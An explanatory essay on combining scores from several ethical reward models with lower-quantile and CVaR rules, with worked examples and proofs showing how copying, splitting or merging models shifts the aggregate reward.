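# How quantile aggregation of ethical reward models depends on how ethical theories are individuated

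## How several ethical scores are combined into one reward

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train large language models. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many developers train one reward model to cover everything they want. Others train a separate model for each quality or principle, and then need a rule for combining the scores into one.

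When the principles are ethical, that rule determines how to reward a response that scores well by one moral view and badly by another. It can also make the reward depend on how developers divide ethical theories into models, a choice that looks like bookkeeping. If one developer trains a single model for utilitarianism and another trains two, for two kinds of utilitarianism, they may end up rewarding different behaviour even if they agree about ethics. Philosophers call the choice of where one theory stops and the next begins the individuation of theories.

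### Training a reward model on one principle

The usual recipe, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, set out, starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. The developer then fits a scoring function r so that gaps between scores predict the annotator's picks:

P(first response preferred) = σ(r(x, first) − r(x, second))

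Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives an even chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model.

A developer can train a reward model for a single principle by changing only the question put to the labeller. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had another language model pick the response that better fitted a named principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". A developer could similarly ask which response a utilitarian would prefer. The resulting model would represent the labeller's understanding of utilitarianism, which may differ from a philosopher's. Rewards can also be defined without comparisons. *MoralReason* (2025) describes rewards for utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning that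 rest partly on keywords, and acknowledges that these may miss moral nuance.

### Why combine several views

The main reason to combine scores from several ethical theories is that nobody has settled which theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, argue that an agent acting in the real world may therefore have to spread its belief over several theories. In their simple simulated environments, doing so helped curb the extreme behaviour that came from committing to one theory. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) repeats Kyle Bogosian's statistical point that, where disagreement is wide, a judgement based on any single theory is unlikely to be right. A more practical reason comes from *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which leaves the choice of theories to the people who must approve a system, such as owners, regulators or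 those it affects, and expects those theories to conflict.

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from philosophy. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a view, between 0 and 1, and credences over rival views sum to 1. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons a view gives for choosing an option, written as a number. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC: choose the option a with the highest value of

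EC(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a)

where Cᵢ is the credence in view i and Wᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on that view. Ecoffet and Lehman use the same sum as a reward function, with credences that come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders.

One of MacAskill and Ord's cases shows the appeal of maximizing expected value. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving the whole vial to one patient yields 50 units of welfare if it is the human or 100 if it is the chimpanzee, and none for the other patient. Splitting it yields 49 units for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts in full. If it counts for nothing, treating only the human is worth 50, treating only the chimpanzee is worth 0, and splitting the drug is worth 49. If it counts in full, the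 values are 50, 100 and 98. The expected values are 50, 50 and 73.5. Splitting the drug seems clearly the sensible choice, even though it isn't the best option on either view.

MacAskill and Ord argue for MEC by analogy with empirical uncertainty, which people already weigh by expected value. They think it would be odd to treat moral uncertainty differently. They do not insist on risk neutrality. If a cautious rule turns out to be right for empirical uncertainty, they would apply it to moral uncertainty too.

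### Two cautious rules

A developer might want a more cautious rule than an average, because an average lets a very good score on one ethical view offset a very bad score on another. Suppose a man asks an assistant to draft a letter to his dying father, who keeps asking about the family shop, which has closed. Letter A says that business is fine, and letter B gently tells the truth. Five reward models score the two letters on a common scale. The numbers are invented.

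| View | What it looks to | Letter A (false comfort) | Letter B (gentle truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | rules, such as a rule against lying | −4 | 3 |
| Virtue ethics | good character | 1 | 2 |
| Contractualist | principles nobody could reasonably reject | 3 | 2 |
| Ethics of care | the needs of people close to us | 6 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | total welfare | 5 | 0 |

Each model gets a weight, here 0.2, and the weights sum to 1. The designer then chooses a share α of the weight to worry about, say 0.3.

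The *lower quantile* at α is the lowest score such that models scoring at or below it carry at least α of the weight:

Q(α) = the smallest score s with (total weight of models scoring ≤ s) ≥ α

For letter A, the score of −4 has a weight of 0.2, which is less than α. Adding the weight of the model that scored 1 brings the total to 0.4, so the lower quantile is 1. For letter B, the lower quantile is 0. Williams used this kind of rule in training, with α set to one third.

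*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst-scoring share α of the weight. The name comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) built a method of portfolio optimization around it. Other authors call it expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that works even when several outcomes tie or when α falls in the middle of one outcome's weight. With the sign set so that higher scores are better, it comes to

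CVaR(α) = (1/α) × [T + (α − B) × Q(α)]

where B is the total weight of the models scoring strictly below Q(α), and T is the sum of weight times score over those same models. For letter A, T is 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8 and B is 0.2. The worst 0.3 of the weight still needs another 0.1, which comes from the model that scored 1. So CVaR is (−0.8 + 0.1 × 1)/0.3, or about −2.33. For letter B it is 0.

| Rule | Letter A | Letter B | Higher |
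|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −4 | 0 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.3 | −2.33 | 0 | B |
| Lower quantile, α = 0.3 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Median | 3 | 2 | A |
| Mean | 2.2 | 1.4 | A |

These rules coincide for some values of α. If α is no larger than the weight of the worst-scoring model, both the lower quantile and CVaR equal the minimum. At α = 0.5, the lower quantile equals the median. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, while the lower quantile equals the maximum and so is not cautious at all.

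The two cautious rules disagree about the letters because of the −4. If that score were −400, the lower quantile for letter A would still be 1, but CVaR would fall to about −266. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, make the same criticism of banks that measure risk by a quantile, which marks where the worst cases begin but does not reflect how bad they get. A developer who uses a lower quantile to guard against moral disaster should know that a disastrous score with a small enough share of the weight leaves the quantile unchanged.

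Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is continuous in α, while a quantile can jump. For letter A, raising α from 0.20 to 0.21 moves the lower quantile from −4 to 1, but moves CVaR only from −4 to about −3.76. This matters for individuation because adding or dividing models shifts weight, and a small shift can make a quantile jump.

### Reading a quantile off a handful of scores

The method software uses to compute a quantile matters when there are only five scores, though it hardly matters with thousands. In *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages*, Hyndman and Fan found many different definitions of a quantile in use, sometimes within one package. The numerical library NumPy offers nine methods from their classification, plus a few others.

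The methods fall into two broad families. A *rank* method sorts the scores and returns one of them, as the definition of the lower quantile above does. An *interpolation* method finds a position in the sorted list and returns an intermediate number if that position falls between two scores. The common "linear" version places the quantile α(n − 1) steps above the lowest of n scores, where each step goes from one score to the next. Letter A has five scores, so with α = 0.3 the position is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 steps above the lowest. This is a fifth of the way from the second score, 1, to the third, 3, so the interpolated quantile is 1.4, a score that no view gave the letter.

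The documentation for *torch.quantile*, a function in the widely used neural-network library PyTorch, has a starker example. For the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 at level 0.6, the function returns 1, 1.5, 1.8 or 2, depending on the method selected. Linear interpolation is the default in both PyTorch and NumPy, so a developer who doesn't choose a method is probably using interpolation without realizing it.

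CVaR largely avoids this problem because, under Acerbi and Tasche's definition, it depends only on the scores, their weights and α. The problem remains in a popular shortcut, which sorts n scores, rounds nα down to a whole number and averages that many of the lowest scores. The shortcut works well for large samples, but with five models and α = 0.3, it rounds 1.5 down to 1 and gives letter A a score of −4 instead of −2.33.

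### Scores have no common zero or unit until someone supplies one

The scores for the two letters are comparable because the example was constructed that way. Scores from trained reward models are not automatically comparable. As Wang and colleagues point out, comparison data determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt.

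This is a serious problem for a cautious rule. Adding 6 to both deontological scores gives letter A 2 and letter B 9, and the new scores fit the training data just as well as the old ones. The mean still favours letter A by 0.8. But the minimum for letter A is now 1 and its CVaR is about 1.33, while letter B stays at 0 on both. The minimum and CVaR therefore now favour letter A, which is false, when before they favoured letter B, which is truthful.

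The choice of unit is a problem for the mean as well. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that for many theories, if the numbers W represent the theory, then so do kW + c for any positive k and any c. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that recording one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils" gives the second undue weight in the sum. Doubling the deontological scores for the letters, to −8 and 6, reverses their ranking by lowering the mean for letter A to 1.4 and raising the mean for letter B to 2.

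Bradley-Terry training gives scores a unit of sorts, because the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the labeller prefers one to the other. But the gap measures how predictable the labeller's choice is, not how much is morally at stake. A labeller applying a rule against lying may be almost certain to reject a response that contains a trivial white lie, and that alone makes the gap large.

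So MEC needs the units of different views to match, but not their zeros. The minimum, the lower quantile and CVaR are meant to be more cautious than MEC, but they require more information. They need the zeros to match too, because they depend on which views give lower scores than others. MacAskill and colleagues call these two conditions *unit-comparability* and *level-comparability*.

Developers can set the zero point of a reward score by choosing a reference response. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used canned replies such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and set the zero at the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. They then took the logarithm of the sigmoid of each score's difference from its reference and summed the results, which penalizes a weak score more than a plain sum does. In their worked example, one response beats the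 reference with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw sums are equal, but the transformed sum is higher for the balanced response, whose two probabilities have a product about 1.8 times as large. The zero still depends on a judgement about what counts as good enough on each principle.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to normalize ethical theories' scores to a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Ted Lockhart's proposal to equalize the range of each theory's scores across the available options, and a later proposal by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord to equalize their variance across all possible options. Lockhart's method can trade off the same two theories differently from one choice to the next. The variance method needs a measure over all possible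 options, and it is not obvious that a principled one exists. Some theories have no scale to normalize. Kant's ethics, for example, sorts acts into those that violate the moral law and those that do not, without measuring how bad a violation is, but a reward model trained on Kantian comparisons will still produce a scale.

### Equal weighting and credence weighting

The example used *equal weighting*, which gives every reward model the same weight, in this case 0.2 for each of five models. A view's total weight then depends on how many models represent it. Under *credence weighting*, a model's weight is the credence assigned to its view. If the developer divides a view among several models, that credence is split among them.

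If the developer's credences are 0.35 in the deontological view, 0.35 in the utilitarian view and 0.1 in each of the other three, the expected choiceworthiness is 1.35 for letter A and 1.45 for letter B. The lower quantile at 0.3 changes more sharply, dropping from 1 to −4 for letter A because the deontological model alone now carries more than 0.3 of the weight. It stays at 0 for letter B. Both rules now favour letter B, the true one, instead of letter A, the false one they favoured under equal weighting.

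Weighting reward models equally in effect gives an ethical view more credence the more models represent it, though it can look neutral. Common software encourages equal weighting. PyTorch's quantile function accepts no weights, and NumPy's accepts them for only one method, a rank method that is not the default. In *Merging very limited weights support for quantiles/percentiles*, a message to the NumPy mailing list, a developer explained the restriction partly by saying that "weights" has several meanings. A weight can stand for repeated observations or correct for bias in a sample. This ambiguity also matters for ethical scores, because two reward models that agree might be two pieces of evidence about one view or the same piece counted twice.

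### Copying, splitting and coarsening

A developer can change the list of models in three ways without changing any deeper moral conviction.

*Copying* means adding a model whose scores are identical or nearly identical to those of an existing model. A developer who already has a model for "do not lie" might add one for "be truthful", with a differently worded instruction to the labeller. If the two models give practically every response the same or nearly the same score, the longer list covers no wider a range of moral opinion.

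*Splitting* means replacing one view with several versions that may score options differently. Utilitarianism, for example, can be split into total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by welfare per person. Suppose a policy would add 50 people with a welfare of 4 each to a population of 100 people with a welfare of 10 each. Total welfare would rise from 1,000 to 1,200 and average welfare would fall from 10 to 8, so the outcome would be better under total utilitarianism and worse under average utilitarianism. When the number of people is fixed, as in the case of the letters, the two versions rank outcomes identically, and splitting the view is hard to tell apart from copying it.

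In *coarsening*, by contrast, the developer replaces several views or principles with one that stands for all of them. For example, a single "deontological" model might replace separate models for "do not lie", "keep your promises" and "respect confidences". Someone then has to decide how the merged model should score a response that protects a confidence by lying. The separate models would have given that response different scores, and this conflict is no longer visible in the merged model's single score.

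No list of theories is obviously the correct one to start from. MacAskill and Ord allow that the "theories" in their framework may be complete moral systems or single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. *MoralReason* uses three frameworks and proposes adding more. The same formula could take thirteen principles, three, or one for every school in a textbook.

Copying, splitting and coarsening theories each raise two questions: whether the change alters the decision, which is a matter of arithmetic, and whether it should, which is a matter of ethics. MacAskill and Ord object to one rival of MEC, the rule of following one's most credible theory, because its advice changes with how finely one divides the theories. Requiring a rule's advice to stay the same seems right for a bare copy, which adds no moral information. A split is harder to judge, because a developer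 who separates total from average utilitarianism may have learned of a disagreement that was already there, and a good rule might respond to it.

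## Calculation: what copies of a reward model do to a quantile and to CVaR

Copying is the easiest of the three changes to analyze. A copy adds no new moral opinion, so any change in the decision must come from the weights. The example uses three views, utilitarian (U), deontological (D) and virtue-ethical (V), each with one reward model. The models score two responses, A and B, on a common scale, and the scores are again invented.

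| View | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| U | 9 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 4 |
| V | 6 | 5 |

D gives A a far lower score than the other two do. The share α is 0.3 unless stated otherwise.

### One extra model reverses the choice

Under equal weighting, each model has a weight of 1/3. This is more than 0.3, so the lower quantile is the lowest score. A gets 1 and B gets 4, so training favours B.

The developer then adds a second utilitarian model with the same scores as the first. Each of the four models has a weight of 0.25, so the lowest score alone no longer carries 0.3 of the weight, and the quantile moves up to the second-lowest score. The sorted scores are 1, 6, 9 and 9 for A and 4, 5, 5 and 5 for B, so A now wins by 6 to 5.

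The deciding score of 6 came from V, although U was the model copied. Copying V would have had the same effect, because either copy reduces D's share of the weight. Adding a second deontological model instead would have left B ahead by 4 to 1. The reversal also occurs if the rank method is replaced with NumPy's default linear interpolation, which puts B ahead by 4.6 to 4 before the copy and A ahead by 5.5 to 4.9 after it.

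CVaR moves in the same direction, but slowly. With four models, the worst 0.3 of the weight for A consists of D's 0.25 and another 0.05 from V, so CVaR is (0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 6)/0.3, or 1.83. For B it is 4.17. Further copies of U give these results:

| Models for U | Models in all | Quantile, A | Quantile, B | CVaR, A | CVaR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.83 | 4.17 |
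| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 3.76 | 4.52 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4.42 | 4.58 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4.93 | 4.63 |

Under CVaR, A wins only when U has at least seven models, six of them redundant. A designer could easily add one redundant model by accident, but is much less likely to add six that way.

The copies also undo the developer's choice of α. U gives the top score to both responses (it ties with V on B), and adding m copies of a top scorer to n models has the same effect as raising α to α(n + m)/n with the original n models. This holds until the worst-scoring share includes the copies as well as the original. One copy of U raises the effective α from 0.3 to 0.4, and six copies raise it to 0.9. With six copies, a developer who meant to protect the worst-off 30% of moral opinion would be averaging the worst-scoring 90% of it, which is nearly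 the plain mean.

### When a lone dissenter drops out

The pattern in the quantile columns follows from a short formula. With n equally weighted models, the r lowest scores carry r/n of the weight. The lower quantile is the score at the smallest r for which r/n is at least α, so

Q(α) = the score of rank ⌈αn⌉, counting from the lowest,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. NumPy's "inverted_cdf" method applies this rule.

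A lone dissenter sets the quantile only if ⌈αn⌉ is 1, which means that n is no more than 1/α. Its score therefore stops affecting the quantile, however low it is, once there are four models at α = 0.3 or eleven at α = 0.1. With linear interpolation, the score keeps some influence slightly longer, until n reaches 1 + 1/α.

More generally, if d models share the lowest score, they set the quantile when d/n is at least α.

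Williams's training runs used α = 1/3 with twelve principle models. The formula gives rank 4, so three of the twelve could score a response as catastrophic without changing the reward. The paper gives the number of principles as twelve but lists thirteen names. With thirteen models, the rank would be 5, and four models could score a response as catastrophic without changing the reward.

With twelve models and α = 1/3, αn is a whole number, so the score chosen depends on the rounding convention. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010), a study of risk estimates in finance, rounds αn down and adds one. This differs from the convention above only when αn is whole, and then the two pick neighbouring scores. In the example with U, D and V, setting α to exactly 1/3 makes B win by 4 to 1 under the convention above and A win by 6 to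 5 under the paper's, even before any model is copied. With such short lists, a developer would do well to check which of the two scores the code picks.

Under CVaR the dissenter never drops out completely. It has weight 1/n, and CVaR averages over the worst-scoring share α, so once n reaches 1/α, the dissenter makes up 1/(αn) of that share. In the example this is 83% with four models and 37% with nine. With twelve models at α = 1/3 it is 25%.

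A low enough score can therefore still decide the outcome under CVaR. With seven models for U, A leads B by only 4.93 to 4.63. If D had scored A at 0 instead of 1, A's CVaR would be 4.56 and B would win. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), risk theorists introduced CVaR because the quantile lacks this sensitivity.

### How many copies restore a dissenter

Copying works in the other direction too. Suppose a list has n models, one of which dissents, and the developer wants the dissenting view to set the quantile again. If that view has k models in all, its share of the weight is k/(k + n − 1), and this must be at least α. Rearranging gives

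k ≥ α(n − 1)/(1 − α).

With eleven other models and α = 1/3, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the dissenting view needs six models, or five copies besides the original. As a check, six dissenters among seventeen models fill the six lowest places, and 17/3 rounds up to 6. Five among sixteen are one too few, because 16/3 also rounds up to 6. Restoration takes fewer models when α is smaller. At α = 0.1, two dissenting models are enough against eleven others.

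The same threshold applies to CVaR, which equals the dissenter's score once the dissenting view holds at least α of the weight. Unlike the quantile, though, CVaR falls gradually before the threshold is reached. Suppose eleven models score a response 10, the dissenting view scores it 0, and α is 1/3. As the number of dissenting models goes from one to six, CVaR falls from 7.5 to 5.4, 3.6, 2.0, 0.6 and 0. The quantile stays at 10 for the first five and drops to 0 at the sixth.

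Under equal weighting, whoever controls the list of models can cancel or restore a moral objection without changing any scores. This can happen unintentionally. If a developer finds it easy to write many principles about honesty but writes only one about fairness, objections based on honesty become more likely to affect the aggregate.

### A near-duplicate is no safer than an exact copy

Two trained models rarely agree on every score, so most real copies will be approximate. Under equal weighting, adding a nearly redundant model can have a substantial effect, and that effect need not vanish as the redundancy becomes complete.

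Suppose the new utilitarian model scores A at 8.9 and B at 5.1, close to the original's 9 and 5. The sorted scores are then 1, 6, 8.9 and 9 for A, and 4, 5, 5 and 5.1 for B. A wins by 6 to 5, as it did with the exact copy. Shrinking the differences to 0.01, or to zero, doesn't change this result. As the new model's scores approach U's, the list of four models approaches the list with U counted twice, not the original list of three. The effect comes from the new model's weight, which is 0.25 however little its scores differ from U's.

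If the near-duplicate instead takes part of U's existing weight, the effect does vanish as its scores approach U's. An exact copy that shares U's weight changes nothing. If the near-duplicate's scores differ from U's by at most ε, then the quantile, CVaR, the minimum and the mean each differ by at most ε from their values with an exact copy. This holds because all four rules rise by exactly ε when every score rises by ε, and none of them falls when a score rises.

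Sharing weight requires a person or procedure to identify models that represent the same view. A filter that deletes models with identical scores would miss a near-duplicate. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) makes the same criticism of earlier guarantees against copying, calling them very brittle because a little noise defeats them. The paper studies benchmarks that combine scores from many tasks. It treats each task as a voter and proposes that similar tasks share weight according to a measure of distance, which the designer has to supply.

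Berriaud and Wattenhofer also found that the most natural way of sharing weight can make a model's weight jump after a negligible change. With one isolated model and a tight cluster of three, it seems reasonable to give half the weight to the isolated model and half to the cluster, and to treat models alike when their positions are symmetrical. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one, and the third gets 1/4. Tiny adjustments to the same cluster can produce either arrangement. They therefore replace the requirement that a cluster's total weight stay fixed with weaker conditions, one of which is that adding a near-copy should barely affect the weights of distant models. The jump itself would do little harm to a quantile or CVaR, because if the three models give nearly the same scores and their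 total weight is fixed, it hardly matters how that weight is divided among them.

Voting theorists have studied a related problem in which the duplicates are candidates. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) starts from a condition that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987: if every voter ranks two candidates next to each other, making them clones, removing one should not change who wins, except that the remaining clone may win in place of the one removed. Three well-known voting rules meet this condition for exact clones, but with four or more candidates they don't guarantee it for approximate clones, however close to exact. Here, the responses are the candidates and the reward models are the voters. An election is supposed to count two voters who agree as two people, so Tideman's condition doesn't settle how to count two reward models that agree.

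Duplicate responses can still cause trouble earlier, while each reward model is being trained. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that, under the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons, adding near-duplicate responses to the data can significantly change the scores the model learns. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others. This would protect the scores of a single model, but it does not affect how many models a developer then combines.

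### How far one added model can move the reward

CVaR comes with a guarantee that the quantile lacks. Suppose n equally weighted models score a response, a developer adds one more with equal weight, and all n + 1 scores lie within a range of width R. Then CVaR changes by at most

R/(α(n + 1)).

The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is weight moved times distance. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning algorithms, states the known result that CVaR changes by at most 1/α times this distance. Adding a model lowers each existing model's weight from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). In total, a weight of 1/(n + 1) moves to the new model's score, which is at most R away. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at most R/(n + 1), and dividing by α gives the bound.

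For twelve models on a scale from 0 to 10 with α = 1/3, adding a thirteenth can change CVaR by at most 2.31. The change is exactly 2.31 if the twelve all give 10 and the thirteenth gives 0, so no tighter bound holds for every case. Copies usually change CVaR by much less. The first copy of U changed CVaR for A by 0.83, compared with a bound of 6.67.

The quantile has no such bound. Suppose 1,000 models score a response, 300 of them giving it 0 and 700 giving it 10, with α = 0.3. The rank is 300, so the quantile is 0. Adding one copy of a model that gave 10 raises the rank to 301, and the quantile jumps to 10, the full width of the scale. CVaR rises from 0 to about 0.01.

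Adding one copy of a model can move the quantile no further than the next score up or down in the sorted list. That is a short step when the scores are spread evenly, but if they form two clusters, the step can cross the whole gap between them, however many models there are. Ethical scores seem likely to cluster this way at least some of the time, because a response that breaks a moral rule will score very low on the models that include the rule and acceptably on the rest.

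This may surprise readers of the financial literature, where the quantile has a reputation for being more stable than CVaR. Cont and colleagues took 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, added one more loss of varying size, and found that CVaR was much more sensitive to large losses than the quantile. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) states more generally that an arbitrarily small share of weight on a sufficiently extreme value can change the mean, and a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, by any amount.

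These findings don't conflict with the bound, because they put no limit on how extreme the new value can be. A copy cannot score outside the range of the existing models, so R stays fixed. A new model that isn't a copy might score outside it, especially as scores from Bradley-Terry training have no fixed range. If a badly trained new model returns −1,000, it will severely distort CVaR but may leave the quantile unchanged. A developer who wants the bound to hold for any new model should first clip the scores to a known range.

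The shape of the data is the other part of the explanation. For smoothly distributed losses, Cont and colleagues show that the quantile's sensitivity to one extra observation is inversely proportional to the density of losses around the quantile. Between two clusters of ethical scores the density is close to zero, so the same formula implies a very high sensitivity. They also observe that an extra observation may have no effect in a finite sample, because the result depends heavily on the integer part of αn. Both behaviours appear in the table for U, D and V, where adding the third and fourth utilitarian models leaves A's quantile at 6 and adding the fifth raises it to 9.

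### Rules that exact copies cannot change

The minimum depends only on which scores appear in the list, not how often, so an exact copy never changes it. A near-copy can lower it by no more than the small difference between the two models' scores. The drawback is that every model has a veto, including one that is faulty or misrepresents its principle. A quantile with a fixed α equals the minimum only until n passes 1/α, so some developers may adopt what is in effect a veto rule and later lose it by adding models.

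Credence weighting gives the same protection to every rule discussed so far. Suppose the developer has a credence of one third in each of U, D and V. Two utilitarian models would each get a weight of 1/6, and seven would each get 1/21, while D would keep its weight of 1/3. Since 1/3 is more than 0.3, both the quantile and CVaR equal D's score, and B wins by 4 to 1 however many copies of U there are. Dividing U's credence unevenly among its copies would give the same result.

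This works because a lower quantile and CVaR depend only on how much weight falls on each score. Dividing U's third among identical models leaves a third of the weight on 9 for response A. Under equal weighting, the first copy raises that weight to a half, so the quantile and CVaR are computed from a different distribution. A developer therefore has to divide U's existing credence between U and its copies. Giving the copy a new third and then rescaling all four weights to sum to 1 would give each model a quarter, which is equal weighting again.

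Some cautious rules that resemble CVaR lack this property. One is worst conditional expectation, which Acerbi and Tasche discuss. Applied to reward models, it is the lowest average score of any group of models with more than α of the weight. With α raised to 0.4 and credences of one third, the worst group for A is D and V together, with an average of 3.5. If V's credence is then divided equally between two identical models, D and one half of V form a group with weight 0.5 and an average of 2.67. The result drops even though the distribution of scores is the same. Finer division brings it down towards 1.83, the CVaR at that level.

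Interpolated quantiles have a similar flaw. Copying every model once leaves each view's share of the weight unchanged, so it should not affect the quantile. But for A, linear interpolation gives 4 with three models and 3.5 with six, while the rank method gives 1 in both cases.

Even with credence weighting, the quantile has a sharp threshold, which now lies where a dissenting view's credence equals α. If the developer's credence in D falls from a third to 0.29, with the rest divided equally between U and V, the quantile changes from favouring B, by 4 to 1, to favouring A, by 6 to 5. CVaR still favours B, by 4.03 to 1.17.

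## Calculation: splitting a view into differing versions, and merging them

Adding exact copies of a model doesn't change the aggregate under credence weighting, but most versions of an ethical view differ in some way. If a developer replaces one utilitarian model with a total utilitarian model and an average utilitarian model, the two will score some policies differently. The aggregate can then change even though the developer's credence in utilitarianism has not.

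Suppose a view with credence 0.4 gives a response a score of 5, and all the other views, with a combined credence of 0.6, score it 8. The developer sets α at 0.2. The first view's credence is greater than α, so the lower quantile and CVaR are both 5.

The developer now splits the view into a strict version, with credence 0.1 and a score of 1, and a lenient version, with credence 0.3 and a score of 6.33 (19/3 before rounding). The credences still sum to 0.4 and the credence-weighted average score is still 5, so the expected score over all views stays at 6.8. The worst-scoring 0.2 of the credence now consists of the strict version's 0.1 and 0.1 from the lenient version, so CVaR falls to (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 6.33)/0.2, or 3.67. The lower quantile rises to 6.33 because the strict version's credence of 0.1 is less than α.

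The same split therefore lowers the response's score under one cautious rule, CVaR, and raises it under the other, the quantile. If a rival response scores 4.5 under every view, CVaR ranks the original response above the rival before the split and below it afterwards. If the rival scores 5.5 under every view, the quantile ranks the original response below the rival before the split and above it afterwards.

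The effect also depends on α:

| α | Quantile before | Quantile after | CVaR before | CVaR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.33 | 5 | 3.67 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6.33 | 5 | 4.56 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6.33 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Splitting a view can lower the quantile, raise it or leave it unchanged. CVaR never rises under a split that keeps the view's credence and average score fixed.

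### Why splitting never raises CVaR

With credences as probabilities, let X be the score of a view drawn at random from the finer list, and Y the score of a view drawn at random from the coarser one. Each merged score is the credence-weighted mean of the scores it replaces. The claim is that the CVaR of Y is at least as high as the CVaR of X for every α.

The proof relies on a second way of writing CVaR:

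CVaR(α) = the maximum over c of { c − E[(c − X)⁺]/α }

Here (c − X)⁺ is the amount by which a score falls short of c, or zero if it doesn't, and E is the credence-weighted average. Raising c slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and increases the penalty by that amount times the weight of the views scoring below c, divided by α. Raising c therefore increases the whole expression until the weight below c reaches α, which happens at the lower quantile. With c set to that quantile, the expression equals the average over the worst-scoring share.

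Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced this formula in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999), with the signs reversed because they measured losses. They assumed that losses vary smoothly, which the scores from a handful of reward models never do. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the formula gives the tail average for any distribution with a finite mean, including one with only a few possible values. Rockafellar and Uryasev also extended it to such distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). The version above, in which higher is better, appears in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026).

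The proof then takes four steps.

1. Fix any pass mark c. As a function of the score x, the shortfall (c − x)⁺ is a falling line that flattens out at zero, so it is convex. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. If a view has credence p and score m, and its versions have credences p₁, …, pₖ and scores x₁, …, xₖ, then

 p(c − m)⁺ ≤ p₁(c − x₁)⁺ + … + pₖ(c − xₖ)⁺

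2. Add up these inequalities over all the views. Views that the developer did not split contribute equally to both sides. The result is E[(c − Y)⁺] ≤ E[(c − X)⁺].

3. Divide by α and subtract from c. For this pass mark, the coarser list gives a value at least as high as the finer one.

4. Since this holds for every c, it also holds for the maximum over c. So CVaR for Y is at least CVaR for X.

In the example, a pass mark of 5 gives 5 for the coarser list. It gives only 3 for the finer list, because the strict version, which has credence 0.1, falls short by 4, and this subtracts (0.1 × 4)/0.2 = 2. A pass mark of 6.33 gives 3.67 for both lists. The highest value over all pass marks is 5 for the coarser list and 3.67 for the finer one.

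CVaR doesn't change if every version of the view scores at or above the old quantile, or if every version scores at or below it, because Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when all the versions lie on the same side of c. At α = 0.5 the old quantile is 8 and both versions score less, which is why the last row of the table shows no effect. Splitting the other 0.6 into halves that score 7 and 9 would also leave CVaR unchanged at α = 0.2.

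The theorem describes the reward for a single response, but training depends on how responses compare. A split can lower CVaR for two responses and tends to lower it more for the one on which the versions' scores differ more. Someone who wanted to block a particular response could look for a split that isolates a version scoring it very low, and credence weighting would not prevent this. The theorem also requires the view's total credence to stay fixed. Under equal weighting, splitting a view that scores a response highly gives that view more weight and can raise CVaR, much as copying does.

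### The same result in the theory of financial risk

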